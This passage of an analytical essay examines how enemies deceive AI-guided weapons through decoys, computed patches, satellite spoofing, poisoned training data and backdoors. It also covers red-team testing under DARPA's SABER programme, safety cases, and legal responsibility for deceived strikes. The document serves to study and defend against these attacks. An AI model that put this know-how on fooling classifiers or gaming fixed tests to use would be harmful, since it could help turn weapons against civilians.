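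Most of the aborts would also be false alarms. Suppose the enemy spoofs 10 missions in 1,000 and the detector catches nearly all of them. It would also abort about 450 of the other 990, so only about 2% of aborts would be due to real spoofing. Operators who saw this might well switch the detector off.

To keep unnecessary aborts to 5%, the designers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.17% per check, which would normally make the detector notice real spoofing later or miss subtle cases. They could instead require two alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, this would cut unnecessary aborts to around 1%, but the weapon would respond one check later. In practice, a reflection that causes one false alarm will often cause the next, so the abort rate under the original rule would be lower than 45%, and requiring a second alarm would help less.

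Ferreira and colleagues describe the same problem in cars. A safety monitor that stops the car for every object its laser detects would be easy to build and very safe, but the car would hardly be usable. A less cautious monitor would have to distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, which requires the kind of trained perception it was supposed to check. In a weapon, a sensitive detector has a further drawback, because an enemy who only wants the weapon to abort can trigger the detector on purpose.

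### Matching the defence to the deception

Hardening a classifier does nothing against a good inflatable tank, and a navigation check does nothing against a patch.

| Deception | Most useful defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy that fools one sensor | Require a different kind of sensor to agree | More missed targets, more weight, shorter range |
| Camouflage against one sensor | Accept a detection from either sensor | More false alarms, and less resistance to decoys |
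| False satellite signal | Spoofing detector and a second estimate of position | Unnecessary aborts |
| Computed pattern on a vehicle | Training with patches on the vehicles | Weaker detection in blurred images |
| Small patch, with time and computing to spare | Certified defence | Many more runs per image, and some clean accuracy |
| Corrupted training data | Control and inspection of the data before training | Time and labour, but little in flight |

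The first two rows conflict. Over a road with civilian traffic, requiring agreement seems clearly better. It makes it easier for an enemy to hide trucks from the weapon, but hiding them does not endanger anyone on the road.

For a small drone, training with patches looks like the best first step against computed patterns, because it adds no weight and no computing in flight. Certified defences currently suit machines with large computers and more time, such as a ground station that checks still images. Purification is hard to recommend for either kind of machine on present figures, because it is slow and greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and an enemy in the field can rarely carry out the attacks it resists.

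### Who bears the cost of less resistance

An army may have good reasons to leave a cheap weapon easy to deceive. As an invented example, suppose that a second sensor and a better computer add $1,000 to the price of each weapon and cut the share of weapons the enemy deceives from 30% to 10%. Suppose also that every weapon the enemy doesn't deceive hits its target.

| Weapon | Cost per target hit, without the defence | Cost per target hit, with the defence |
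|---|---|---|
| Drone costing $2,000 | $2,857 | $3,333 |
| Missile costing $200,000 | $285,714 | $223,333 |

The army should buy the defence for the missile but not for the drone. If a drone is cheap enough, sending another is a better response to deception than making each one harder to deceive. The defence would also add weight, which would shorten the drone's range.

That calculation leaves out the harm to people hit by deceived drones. To destroy 1,000 targets, the army needs about 1,429 undefended drones, of which the enemy deceives 429, or 1,111 defended ones, of which the enemy deceives 111. If one deceived drone in 20 attacks civilians, using undefended drones leads to about 21 such attacks instead of 6. The army saves $476,000, or roughly $30,000 for each additional attack on civilians. Its choice is rational by its own accounts because they omit the harm to civilians, who have no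 say in the purchase.

False engagements do some harm to the army itself. Its own troops may be nearby, it has to replace the wasted drone, and attacks on civilians can lose it allies or lead to prosecutions. These consequences deter it less when the civilians live on enemy territory and nobody can establish why the drone hit them. Missed engagements harm the army directly, because the trucks it failed to hit go on to supply the other side. It therefore has more reason to pay for defences against camouflage than for defences against decoys that could draw a drone into a village. Accepting a detection from either sensor would help against camouflage but make the drone more vulnerable to decoys.

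Making a classifier harder to spoof doesn't always make bystanders safer. If the change raises the false-alarm rate on ordinary vehicles by even one percentage point, the drone may attack more civilian cars by mistake than it spares by resisting deception. And if a defence causes many aborts, the army has to launch more drones to hit the same number of targets, and each abandoned drone could come down near bystanders.

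Where a drone is used matters at least as much as its technology. An easily deceived drone may be acceptable over open sea or a stretch of front line that civilians have left, where the main loss from a false engagement is usually the drone itself. Over a town, its low price is a poor reason to accept a higher risk to the people below. An army could set one maximum rate of false engagements for each kind of area and apply it to every weapon, regardless of price. It could then still buy the $2,000 drone without the defence, but would have to keep it away from places where its errors would exceed the limit.

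## Testing against an adversary and what the results can support

An army that sets a maximum rate of false engagements for a town must test whether a weapon stays below it. Testers can run the weapon many times in conditions like those it will meet and count the failures, which is how engineers measure reliability. They can also use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon fail.

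### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose testers send 300 civilian vehicles, one at a time, past the hypothetical munition that searches a road for army trucks, and it attacks none of them. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If p is the true probability that it attacks such a vehicle, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

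(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which means p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

They can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it were higher, at least 95% of such test series would produce at least one failure. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, unless there are very few trials.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
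|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the munition meets the goal of one false confirmation in 10,000 encounters.

A single demonstration falls in the first row. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a closed military test in which a system made by the startup Scout AI found an unarmed truck and destroyed it with an explosive drone, without human intervention during the attack. One success is compatible with a system that fails 19 times in 20.

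The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers drive the same white van past the munition 300 times on one sunny afternoon, they learn little more than they would from a single pass. The calculation also assumes that the test vehicles and conditions are a fair sample of those the munition will meet in use.

An enemy makes that second assumption false. Suppose the munition attacks any van with a certain kind of load on its roof, and one vehicle in 1,000 is such a van. The chance that 300 randomly chosen vehicles include none is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the testers would probably see no failures and report a rate below 1%. That report would be correct for ordinary traffic, where the true rate is 0.1%. But an enemy who discovers the flaw can put the load on every van he wants attacked, and the failure rate for those vans is 100%. The 1% limit doesn't apply to them because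 the testers sampled ordinary traffic.

### Searching for the worst case

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised and organised to imitate a potential adversary's attacks, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The team aims to improve security by showing what successful attacks do and which defences work.

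A red team looking for the munition's weakness would study how it sees vehicles, guess that roof loads matter, and test vehicles carrying them, rather than sample traffic. One success that the team can repeat proves that the weakness exists. Failing to find a weakness is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and access. A week of failed attempts by people who have never seen the model is weak evidence of safety, while several months of attempts by people who can inspect it is much better evidence.

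Testers can combine the two methods. The red team first searches for the most effective deception it can find. The testers then repeat that deception unchanged, with vehicles, distances and weather chosen at random. If 300 such trials produce no false engagements, the 1% limit applies to that deception in those conditions. Attempts from the search cannot count towards the 300, because the team changed its method after seeing each result.

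The number of trials needed grows with the number of deceptions tested. If testers run 300 trials on each of five deceptions, they have 95% confidence in each limit, but their confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75%. For 95% confidence in all five together, they need 99% in each, which takes about 460 trials per deception, or 2,300 in total. At 20 flights a day, that takes nearly four months. Testers with less time have to accept a looser limit or test fewer deceptions.

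### Why a defence can pass a fixed test and then fail

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, such as patches computed against an undefended detector. These tests leave out adaptive attacks, which an enemy designs to beat the defence itself.

Suppose a filter removes patches by looking for squares of sharply contrasting colour. If every patch in the test collection has sharp contrasts, the filter removes them all and gets a perfect score, but the score shows only that the test patches had this feature in common. An attacker who knows about the filter will search for a pattern that gets past both the filter and the detector.

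A defence can also pass a test by disrupting it. VisionGuard, the purification method intended for drones, may get part of its score from hiding the gradients that many attacks rely on.

Even a modest improvement in an attack can change the conclusion about whether a defence works, as Wang, Lau and colleagues found when they strengthened their own attack on the car detector they had hardened. They were right to test further, because developers who want a defence to work have little reason to keep looking for stronger attacks once it does. An outside red team has an incentive to keep looking.

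NIST says that security evaluations of any AI system have to keep changing because real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. It recommends competitions in which people attack real models. The problem is worse for weapons because their designers have to settle on a defence before the enemy responds to it, so a test result covers only the attacks known at the time. A certified defence also holds against attacks discovered later, if they fall within the assumptions of its proof.

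### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's earlier programme on this subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began around 2020 and focused on defence. It supported research into why trained models can be deceived, defences meant to work against many kinds of attack, and shared software for evaluating those defences.

SABER, which DARPA opened to proposals in March 2025, concentrates on attack. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that DARPA wanted to assess vulnerabilities and was not interested in defence, although the red team would share what it learned with the systems' developers. The solicitation for Bastian's programme explains this focus by noting that laboratory studies usually give the attacker full control of the input and full access to the model, so their success rates are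 an upper bound. Nobody knows how close an enemy could come to that bound in the field.

The Pentagon has a process for red-team testing of its computer networks, but not of the AI in its weapons and vehicles. According to Bastian's briefing, it lacked suitable tools, procedures for using them, test grounds where a team could attack a system physically and digitally at once, and guidelines for certifying the teams. DARPA wants to build one model red team that can keep adopting new techniques, and eventually software that recommends which attacks to try on a given system.

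The team will combine physical changes to the scene, inputs computed to deceive a model, cyber intrusion, and electronic warfare, which uses transmitted energy to disrupt sensors and signals. According to the briefing, no earlier work had combined all four. The techniques can support each other. For example, copying the model through a cyber intrusion gives the team the white-box access that makes a computed pattern more effective, and jamming the control link cuts off the operator who might have noticed the pattern.

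DARPA limits the programme to attacks that act through the AI. The team may alter a model or its camera feed so that a vehicle steers the wrong way, but may not take over the steering directly. Evidence about ordinary hacking must therefore come from other tests.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Its task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
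| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal sensor, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | Cameras and possibly a thermal sensor |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise consists of four experiments lasting about a week each. In the first, the team uses existing tools to set a baseline, and in the other three it uses what the contractors have developed. The team has to deal with several sensors at once, and the experiments will also test how easily the defenders can notice an attack.

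Under the solicitation, the team receives no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights before it attacks. The FAQ, published later that month, adds that the experiments will cover several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means the attacker cannot even observe the model's output. Comparing these levels could help show how much an enemy gains by capturing a weapon.

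An example in the solicitation shows why acceptance tests need an adversary. An attacker who gains access to the stored training data could make a model perform worse in one environment while it still does well on test ranges, so thousands of successful trials on those ranges would not reveal the damage.

DARPA will score the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the three θ weights add up to one. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack gives a higher R. The targets for the later experiments in each exercise are 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline.

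This scoring is a sensible way to judge attackers but is hard to use as evidence about safety. In an invented example, θ_P is 0.5 and the other weights are 0.25 each. An attack that slows the vehicle to 80% of its normal speed, with T and C both at 0.5, scores about 1.54. The team could reach the 40% target by cutting T and C to about 0.13 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. Anyone assessing a weapon would need P for each deception and the number of trials used to measure it.

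Readers can also learn little about false engagements from the published measures, because a drone that attacks a bus and one that flies home without attacking anything have both failed their missions. The ground vehicle need not be a weapon, since Bastian gave resupply and casualty evacuation as uses for such machines in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The strike missions in the second exercise most closely resemble the problem of an autonomous weapon, and DARPA could make their results much more informative by reporting attacks on the wrong object separately.

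### Contractors and results so far

BAE Systems received a $3,888,370 contract under Bastian's programme, dated 1 February 2026, according to an award notice. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware leads the development of physical attack techniques and works with Scientific Systems Company, an autonomous systems specialist. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

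No results from SABER appear to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. If the 24 months run from BAE's award, the first exercise will end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance, so the public may never see the most useful figures. DARPA expects several organisations, including the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command, to take over the methods.

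### One claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the munition's designers want to claim that it will not engage civilian vehicles under stated deceptions. No number of trials can prove that it never will, so they have to claim a rate instead. They might claim that, on these roads and in this season, the munition will attack fewer than one in 100 of the civilian vehicles it encounters, even if the enemy uses any of five listed deceptions. Commanders may well decide that one in 100 is too many for a road through villages, but the designers cannot claim a lower rate without more trials.

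| Sub-claim | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The munition rarely attacks civilian vehicles when nobody is deceiving it | Trials with randomly chosen vehicles on similar roads | A new region, season or type of vehicle; a new model version |
| The five deceptions include the worst that this enemy can manage | Threat analysis, intelligence and a red team's search | A new deception in the field; capture of a unit, if the red team worked without the model |
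| Each deception succeeds in fewer than 1% of encounters | About 460 trials of each, without a false engagement | A new model version; a different sensor; an improved deception |
| A false satellite signal does not lead the munition to attack outside the permitted area | Flights with a false signal | New navigation equipment or software |
| The munitions in service match those that the testers flew | Records of training data, software and parts, with a check before loading | An unrecorded update; a new supplier; a break-in at the training database |

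The second sub-claim is the weakest, because nobody can show that a list of deceptions is complete. It is still needed, because without it the designers could make the main claim true by listing only deceptions that don't work. The designers should name the deceptions they considered and left out, so that a commander can judge whether the enemy is likely to use one.

Capture of a munition may void the case, depending on what access the red team had. If the team had the model from the beginning, an enemy with a captured unit knows nothing that the test didn't allow for, though he may have more time and better ideas. If the team could only observe the munition from outside, the case may fail as soon as the enemy recovers an intact unit. The army may not find out when that happens, since a missing munition could be simply lost or in an enemy laboratory. White-box testing is therefore safer for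 anything that an army expects to lose in large numbers.

A new model version removes the evidence for the first and third sub-claims. The evidence for the fourth may still hold if the limits on time and area run in a separate program that the developers did not change. Repeating all 2,300 deception trials after every update would take months, so developers will be tempted to call an update minor and repeat only some of them. With 60 trials per deception and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for each rises to about 5%, even at the lower confidence of 95%. A commander could accept that figure on an empty stretch of front line while the remaining trials continue, and keep the munition away from the villages until they are finished.

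### Combat results or more testing first

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts.

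There is a good case for this approach, because combat shows what an enemy actually does, which a red team can only guess. Test results also go out of date, so an army that spends two years perfecting a weapon against today's decoys may field it against different ones. In the earlier example of the captured munition, faster updates greatly shortened the time it was vulnerable. In The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, West and Strasiser similarly place America's advantage in adapting faster than its adversaries, though they add that urgency "does not excuse imprecision". Delay can also get soldiers hurt or killed doing dangerous work that a machine could have done.

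Critics warned about compressed testing before Agincourt existed. In June, in response to the order to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published a letter in which it asked Hegseth how he would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians if the revision shortened testing. The letter's best argument is that an adversary has a reason to deceive a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians in another country, because American forces could then lose the bases and overflight rights they depend on there. This answers the objection that an enemy gains little from making a weapon hit a civilian van.

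Combat is also a poor test for this kind of deception. Suppose a unit carries out 300 strikes and learns of no false engagements, but can establish what it hit in only 60 of them. Its evidence supports an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of false engagements, not the 1% that 300 verified strikes would support, and only if the 60 are typical. They probably aren't, because strikes deep in enemy territory are the hardest to check, and the enemy can set up deceptions most easily there. An enemy who discovers a serious flaw early may also wait to exploit it until the army has bought thousands of the weapons, so a good record in the first months could encourage the army to buy more of a weapon that the enemy already knows how to deceive.

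Competitions have a different weakness in that they favour whatever the judges count. If a drone earns points for hitting trucks and loses none for attacking a bus, the winner may be the drone with the lowest confidence threshold. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. That would put testers close to the people who use the weapons, but the task force could end up judging systems it is under pressure to deploy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines for career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. She lists no deadline concerning a testing standard.

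Agincourt's approach seems reasonable for missed engagements, because a truck that escapes usually turns up again and the army has a strong incentive to find out why the weapon missed it. The approach is much weaker for showing that a weapon will spare civilians. The Pentagon could keep most of the speed by fielding new weapons early in places without civilians, adding a red team to the competitions and counting every attack on a wrong object against the weapon. A weapon would then need a safety case like the munition's before anyone used it over a town. This would delay some weapons by months, mainly because of the trials.

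The schedule leaves little room for such a delay. According to National Law Review, the Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including weapons, by the 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027. If SABER's schedule began with BAE's contract, its red team will still be testing its first drone that month.

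## Who answers for a weapon that an enemy has deceived

American policy counts an enemy's deception of a weapon as a safety failure. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes, along with coding errors and malfunctions. A drone that attacks a bus because an enemy disguised the bus has therefore failed in the same way as a drone that mistook the bus for a truck, and developers have to reduce the risk of both.

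The directive therefore also requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must make any AI in the weapon resilient against spoofing, and commanders must understand how an enemy's actions could limit what the weapon does. The directive treats deception as part of safety, but for system safety it refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E, which never mentions an adversary in its definitions and gives little help in analysing deception.

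The directive is also an internal rule. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. It doesn't settle whether they or the enemy must answer for the passengers on the disguised bus.

### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and calls for a review every year after that. No new version appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but for now outsiders can hold the Pentagon only to the 2023 text.

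The memorandum could push the revision in either direction. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which might mean shorter reviews. But it also requires AI systems to be robust. That requirement applies to a weapon facing a new decoy, because the memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended operating conditions.

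One of its requirements is that the Pentagon ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. No designer could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. It would rule out every weapon with a camera, because an enemy can degrade a camera with smoke. The drafters probably had suppliers and hackers in mind.

A revised directive could also specify more fully what operators have to do. The current one requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not specify whether a high risk of deception calls for more judgment.

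### Ruses, perfidy and precautions

The main rules on attacks come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that reduce harm to civilians. The attacker must also not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. Together these duties are called precautions in attack.

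The side under attack may use ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, unless they break some other rule. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, cites a manual by legal experts that gives false electronic, optical and acoustic signals as examples of ruses. If a ruse makes a bomb miss and hit a house, this still counts as an attack by the side that dropped the bomb, which should have allowed for ruses it could foresee.

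Perfidy is the main exception. It means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. A soldier who pretends to be wounded and then shoots the person who spares him commits perfidy, because he has exploited the enemy's respect for the law. If soldiers often did this, their enemies would stop sparing the wounded. Hiding under a camouflage net, by contrast, is a ruse, because it only keeps the enemy from seeing the soldier.

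Neither side can use the other's violations to excuse its own. If an enemy hides behind civilians, which is illegal, the attacker must still count those civilians when judging proportionality. An army whose weapon has hit a hospital therefore can't justify the strike merely by proving that the enemy broke the law first.

### When responsibility passes to the enemy

These rules assume that everyone knows who the attacker is. A computed pattern or a backdoor makes this less clear, because the user launched the weapon but the enemy influenced what it hit. Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes that responsibility should depend on foreseeable harm. His argument has five steps:

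1. The strictest duties to protect civilians fall on the attacker. A party that is only defending itself must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh proportionality. If each side can say that the other was the attacker, neither may take the necessary precautions.
2. An act can be an attack even if it involves no violence in itself. A sticker is harmless, and so is a line of computer code, but since the spread of cyber operations lawyers have increasingly looked at whether an act has violent effects.
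3. Effects alone would be too broad a test, because people would answer for harm they could not have foreseen. An act should therefore count as an attack only if its author intends violent effects or can reasonably foresee them.
4. The author of a pattern or backdoor can influence a weapon without taking control of it, and even a careful user may be unable to detect the interference before the weapon fires.
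5. If the author can foresee the harm and the user can't detect its cause, civilians are best protected by giving the attacker's duties to the author.

He concludes that the main responsibility for precautions passes to a countermeasure's author when the author could reasonably foresee its harmful results. He then applies this conclusion to five aims an author might have.

| What the author wants the weapon to do | Is the countermeasure an attack by its author? |
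|---|---|
| Hit its own side | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes |
| Waste its fire on anything except the author's forces | If the author can reasonably foresee harm |
| Make more errors of any kind | If the author can reasonably foresee harm |
| Miss the author's forces | Normally no |

Someone who corrupts training data rarely knows where an army will use the finished weapon, so Kwik thinks this is less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is the most likely to count, because whoever planted it can choose when and where to trigger it.

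The first three steps are fairly secure, since they extend arguments that lawyers have already made about cyber operations. The fourth fits an invisible pattern well but is more doubtful, because people have also fallen for deceptions they had no good way to detect. Kwik mentions false intelligence reports that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. British officials may well have foreseen that some bombs would land on houses, yet few people would say that Britain carried out those attacks. If the side that drops the bombs remains responsible when its intelligence officer is deceived, then shifting responsibility when its software is deceived needs a good reason other than the difficulty of detecting the deception.

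### A tank that the weapon doesn't recognise

Suppose an army paints a tank with a pattern that makes an enemy's drone overlook it. Under the foreseeable-harm test, this is normally not an attack, because the pattern reduces the harm the drone does, and it closely resembles ordinary camouflage. Some lawyers would call any act that seriously weakens an enemy's military capacity an attack, but even then the army could easily take precautions, because the paint adds almost no risk to civilians.

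The drone's users should answer for the attack if it misses the painted tank, flies on and hits a civilian van further down the road. The paint did not cause the drone to misclassify the van, and the users had to allow for other vehicles when they launched it.

The label that the pattern produces is a harder problem. The drone might classify the tank as background, or as an ambulance and therefore spare it. If the tank's crew then destroys the drone's launch team, they have benefited from a rule meant to protect the wounded. Kwik thinks this is not perfidy, because the treaty is about deceiving people and a machine only executes its program. He would be more willing to call it perfidy if an operator saw the label and cancelled the strike. The crew may not know which label the drone gave their tank, since they can see only that it flew past. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), his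 shorter essay for the Lieber Institute, leaves the question open.

His reading seems to miss the purpose of the rule. Someone decided that the drone should spare ambulances, and the pattern exploits that decision even if nobody was watching at the time. If such patterns became common, designers would have reason to remove ambulances from the list of things their weapons spare, and real ambulances would lose protection. A better rule would forbid a pattern if its author knows that it works by making the weapon classify something as protected. An army that knew only that its paint worked, not how, would not break this rule.

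A related trick makes the software report dozens of civilians around an ammunition dump, so that it calls off the attack as disproportionate. Kwik is inclined to say this is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger. That seems right, though the trick could have the same long-term effect on designers' willingness to trust civilian counts.

### A decoy beside a school

Suppose an army places an inflatable tank beside a school to make the enemy waste a missile. The decoy is a lawful ruse, but placing it there draws fire towards the school, which conflicts with the army's duties to take constant care to spare civilians and to protect those under its control against the dangers of military operations. The ban on human shields fits this case less well, because it covers using civilians to deter an attack, and the decoy is meant to attract one.

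The weapon's users are responsible too. The decoy deceived them about the tank but not about the school. They would have had to consider the children even if the tank had been real, so the deception does not excuse them for failing to do so. With an autonomous weapon, they have to consider the children before launch, by excluding the area around the school or not using the weapon in that neighbourhood.

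The answer changes if the school is in an unmarked basement that only the defenders know about. The weapon's users then can't take the school into account, but the defenders who placed the decoy can, by putting it somewhere else. Foreseeable harm works well as a test here because it places the duty on the only side able to prevent the deaths.

The proposed framework covers only countermeasures designed against AI. It would apply to a shed with a pattern that software mistakes for a tank, but not to an inflatable tank that would also fool a pilot. If either stood above a basement with children in it, the children would be in the same danger and whoever placed the decoy would know the same facts. It's hard to see why that person should count as the attacker only in the case of the shed. The framework would be more convincing if it covered both decoys, although it would then call into question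 the traditional rule that whoever fires is responsible for an attack provoked by a ruse.

### A pattern that sends a weapon into a hospital

Responsibility is clearest when an enemy deceives a weapon to cause a massacre. In the Lieber Institute essay's fictional example, opponents of an occupying army hand out toy turtles whose shells carry a pattern that the software in the army's automatic guns classifies as a rifle. The guns kill dozens of people carrying the turtles home from a market. The essay treats handing out the turtles as an attack on civilians, carried out with the army's guns. An enemy who put a pattern on a hospital roof so that a drone would dive into it would be in the same position, and might be guilty of a war crime.

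Suppose instead that the enemy only wants to save a column of trucks. He hangs patterned banners along a street so that the drone will attack the buildings, one of which is a hospital, and he doesn't care which one it hits. Experts disagree about this case. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding statement of the law by a group of specialists, transfers responsibility to someone who intends a weapon to strike indiscriminately, but apparently not to someone who merely foresees that it will. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, calls redirecting violence away from its intended object a "parry" and thinks it does not change the attacker's duties.

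| What the author of the pattern has in mind | Who has the attacker's duties: Kwik | *Oslo Manual* | Boothby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the hospital as the target | Author | Author | Author |
| Foresees harm to civilians but doesn't seek it | Author | User, though the author may breach lighter duties | User |
| Could not have foreseen the harm | User | User | User |

The first of these positions seems best in the middle row. A person who hangs the banners on a street with a hospital can see the danger and could use an empty field instead, whereas the drone's users may not know that the banners exist. But the users should still bear some blame if the hospital was on their maps, because they could have excluded it from the permitted area.

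A serious weakness of any test based on what the deceiver knew or wanted is that these things are hard to prove. Kwik accepts this and suggests that investigators infer knowledge and intent from the technique, since a backdoor triggered beside a hospital can hardly be an accident. But the enemy can take the banners down within minutes, and the weapon's owner, who controls its records, has an interest in finding that an enemy was to blame. A court that saw only the owner's account would have trouble telling a deceived weapon from a badly made one. Kwik answers that his framework is mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know their duties beforehand. That is a reasonable defence of the framework as guidance, but it does little to help the families of the dead.

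The test also gives a pattern's author a reason to avoid finding out what the pattern does. Someone who has never tried it against the weapon can claim the result was a surprise. The word "reasonably" limits this excuse, because a person who interferes with an armed drone over a city should expect civilian harm even without trying the pattern first.

### What a user must do after a bad threat analysis

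The foreseeable-harm view also applies to the weapon's users. It requires them to guard only against countermeasures they can foresee and identify, so a hidden backdoor that every reasonable check missed would not count against them. But a threat analysis that describes a deception makes it foreseeable, so users who have read the analysis can no longer claim that the enemy surprised them.

This could tempt an army not to commission the analysis, but ignorance would be a poor legal excuse. Boothby reads the duty of constant care as requiring everything feasible to keep a weapon robust against known interference that would make it indiscriminate, and an army that refuses to look for weaknesses has hardly done everything feasible. American officials who skipped the analysis would also breach their own directive, which requires tests against realistic countermeasures. Similarly, an army is easier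 to blame for poisoned training data if it collected the images without checking them.

Suppose a red team finds that the hypothetical munition, which searches a road for army trucks, attacks civilian vans with a certain load on the roof. The law of war does not require weapons to be perfect, so the munition's users need not withdraw it everywhere. They could fix the classifier, require a second sensor that the load does not deceive, or use the munition only where there is no civilian traffic. They should also tell the commanders who will choose where to launch it about the flaw. A commander may normally trust the organisation's legal review of a weapon, but not after learning of signs that an enemy has found a way to deceive that weapon.

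Most of this has to happen before launch. The protocol requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but the munition's users can't call it off without a radio link, even if a soldier on the ground reports vans with suspicious loads.

Knowledge of decoys also changes the judgement of proportionality. Suppose that strikes on tanks near houses kill two civilians each on average, and that a commander considers this acceptable for a real tank. If the threat analysis finds that 40% of the tanks the weapon detects will be decoys, each strike destroys only 0.6 of a real tank on average, and

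2 / 0.6 ≈ 3.3

civilians die for each real tank destroyed. Proportionality is not a matter of dividing one number by another, but the commander can't go on using the first figure after learning the second.

If the users launch the munition over a busy road anyway and the enemy loads the vans, both sides should answer for the deaths. The enemy deliberately attacked civilians through the munition, and the users released a weapon they knew the enemy could turn on those civilians, in a place where the enemy had the chance to do so. Kwik agrees that treating one side as the attacker doesn't end the other's duties, and says the user must keep monitoring its weapons and intervene if they become dangerous. His description of responsibility as "transferring" can obscure this, because it suggests that one side stops being responsible when the other becomes responsible.

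### Two more years of talks in Geneva

International rules made specifically for autonomous weapons contain much less about deception. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially harmful or indiscriminate arms, endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, but they don't have to adopt any. This principle also applies only to the weapon's owner, so it doesn't limit where an opponent may place decoys.

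At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not agree that it would be binding, according to Anews. The expert group that drafts it will also recommend its legal status, and could recommend a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument.

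The draft had already lost some provisions that bear on deception. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing a Washington Post report, says that the two countries got negotiators to drop requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", along with a provision for a person to verify a target chosen by AI before the strike. That check would catch many computed patterns but fewer good decoys.

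### Banning unpredictable weapons or relying on existing law

The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. The argument for banning unpredictable ones is that commanders must judge whether an attack's harm will be excessive, and they can't do that without knowing what the weapon is likely to hit. Deception makes this judgment harder, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon's behavior differs most from what its users expect.

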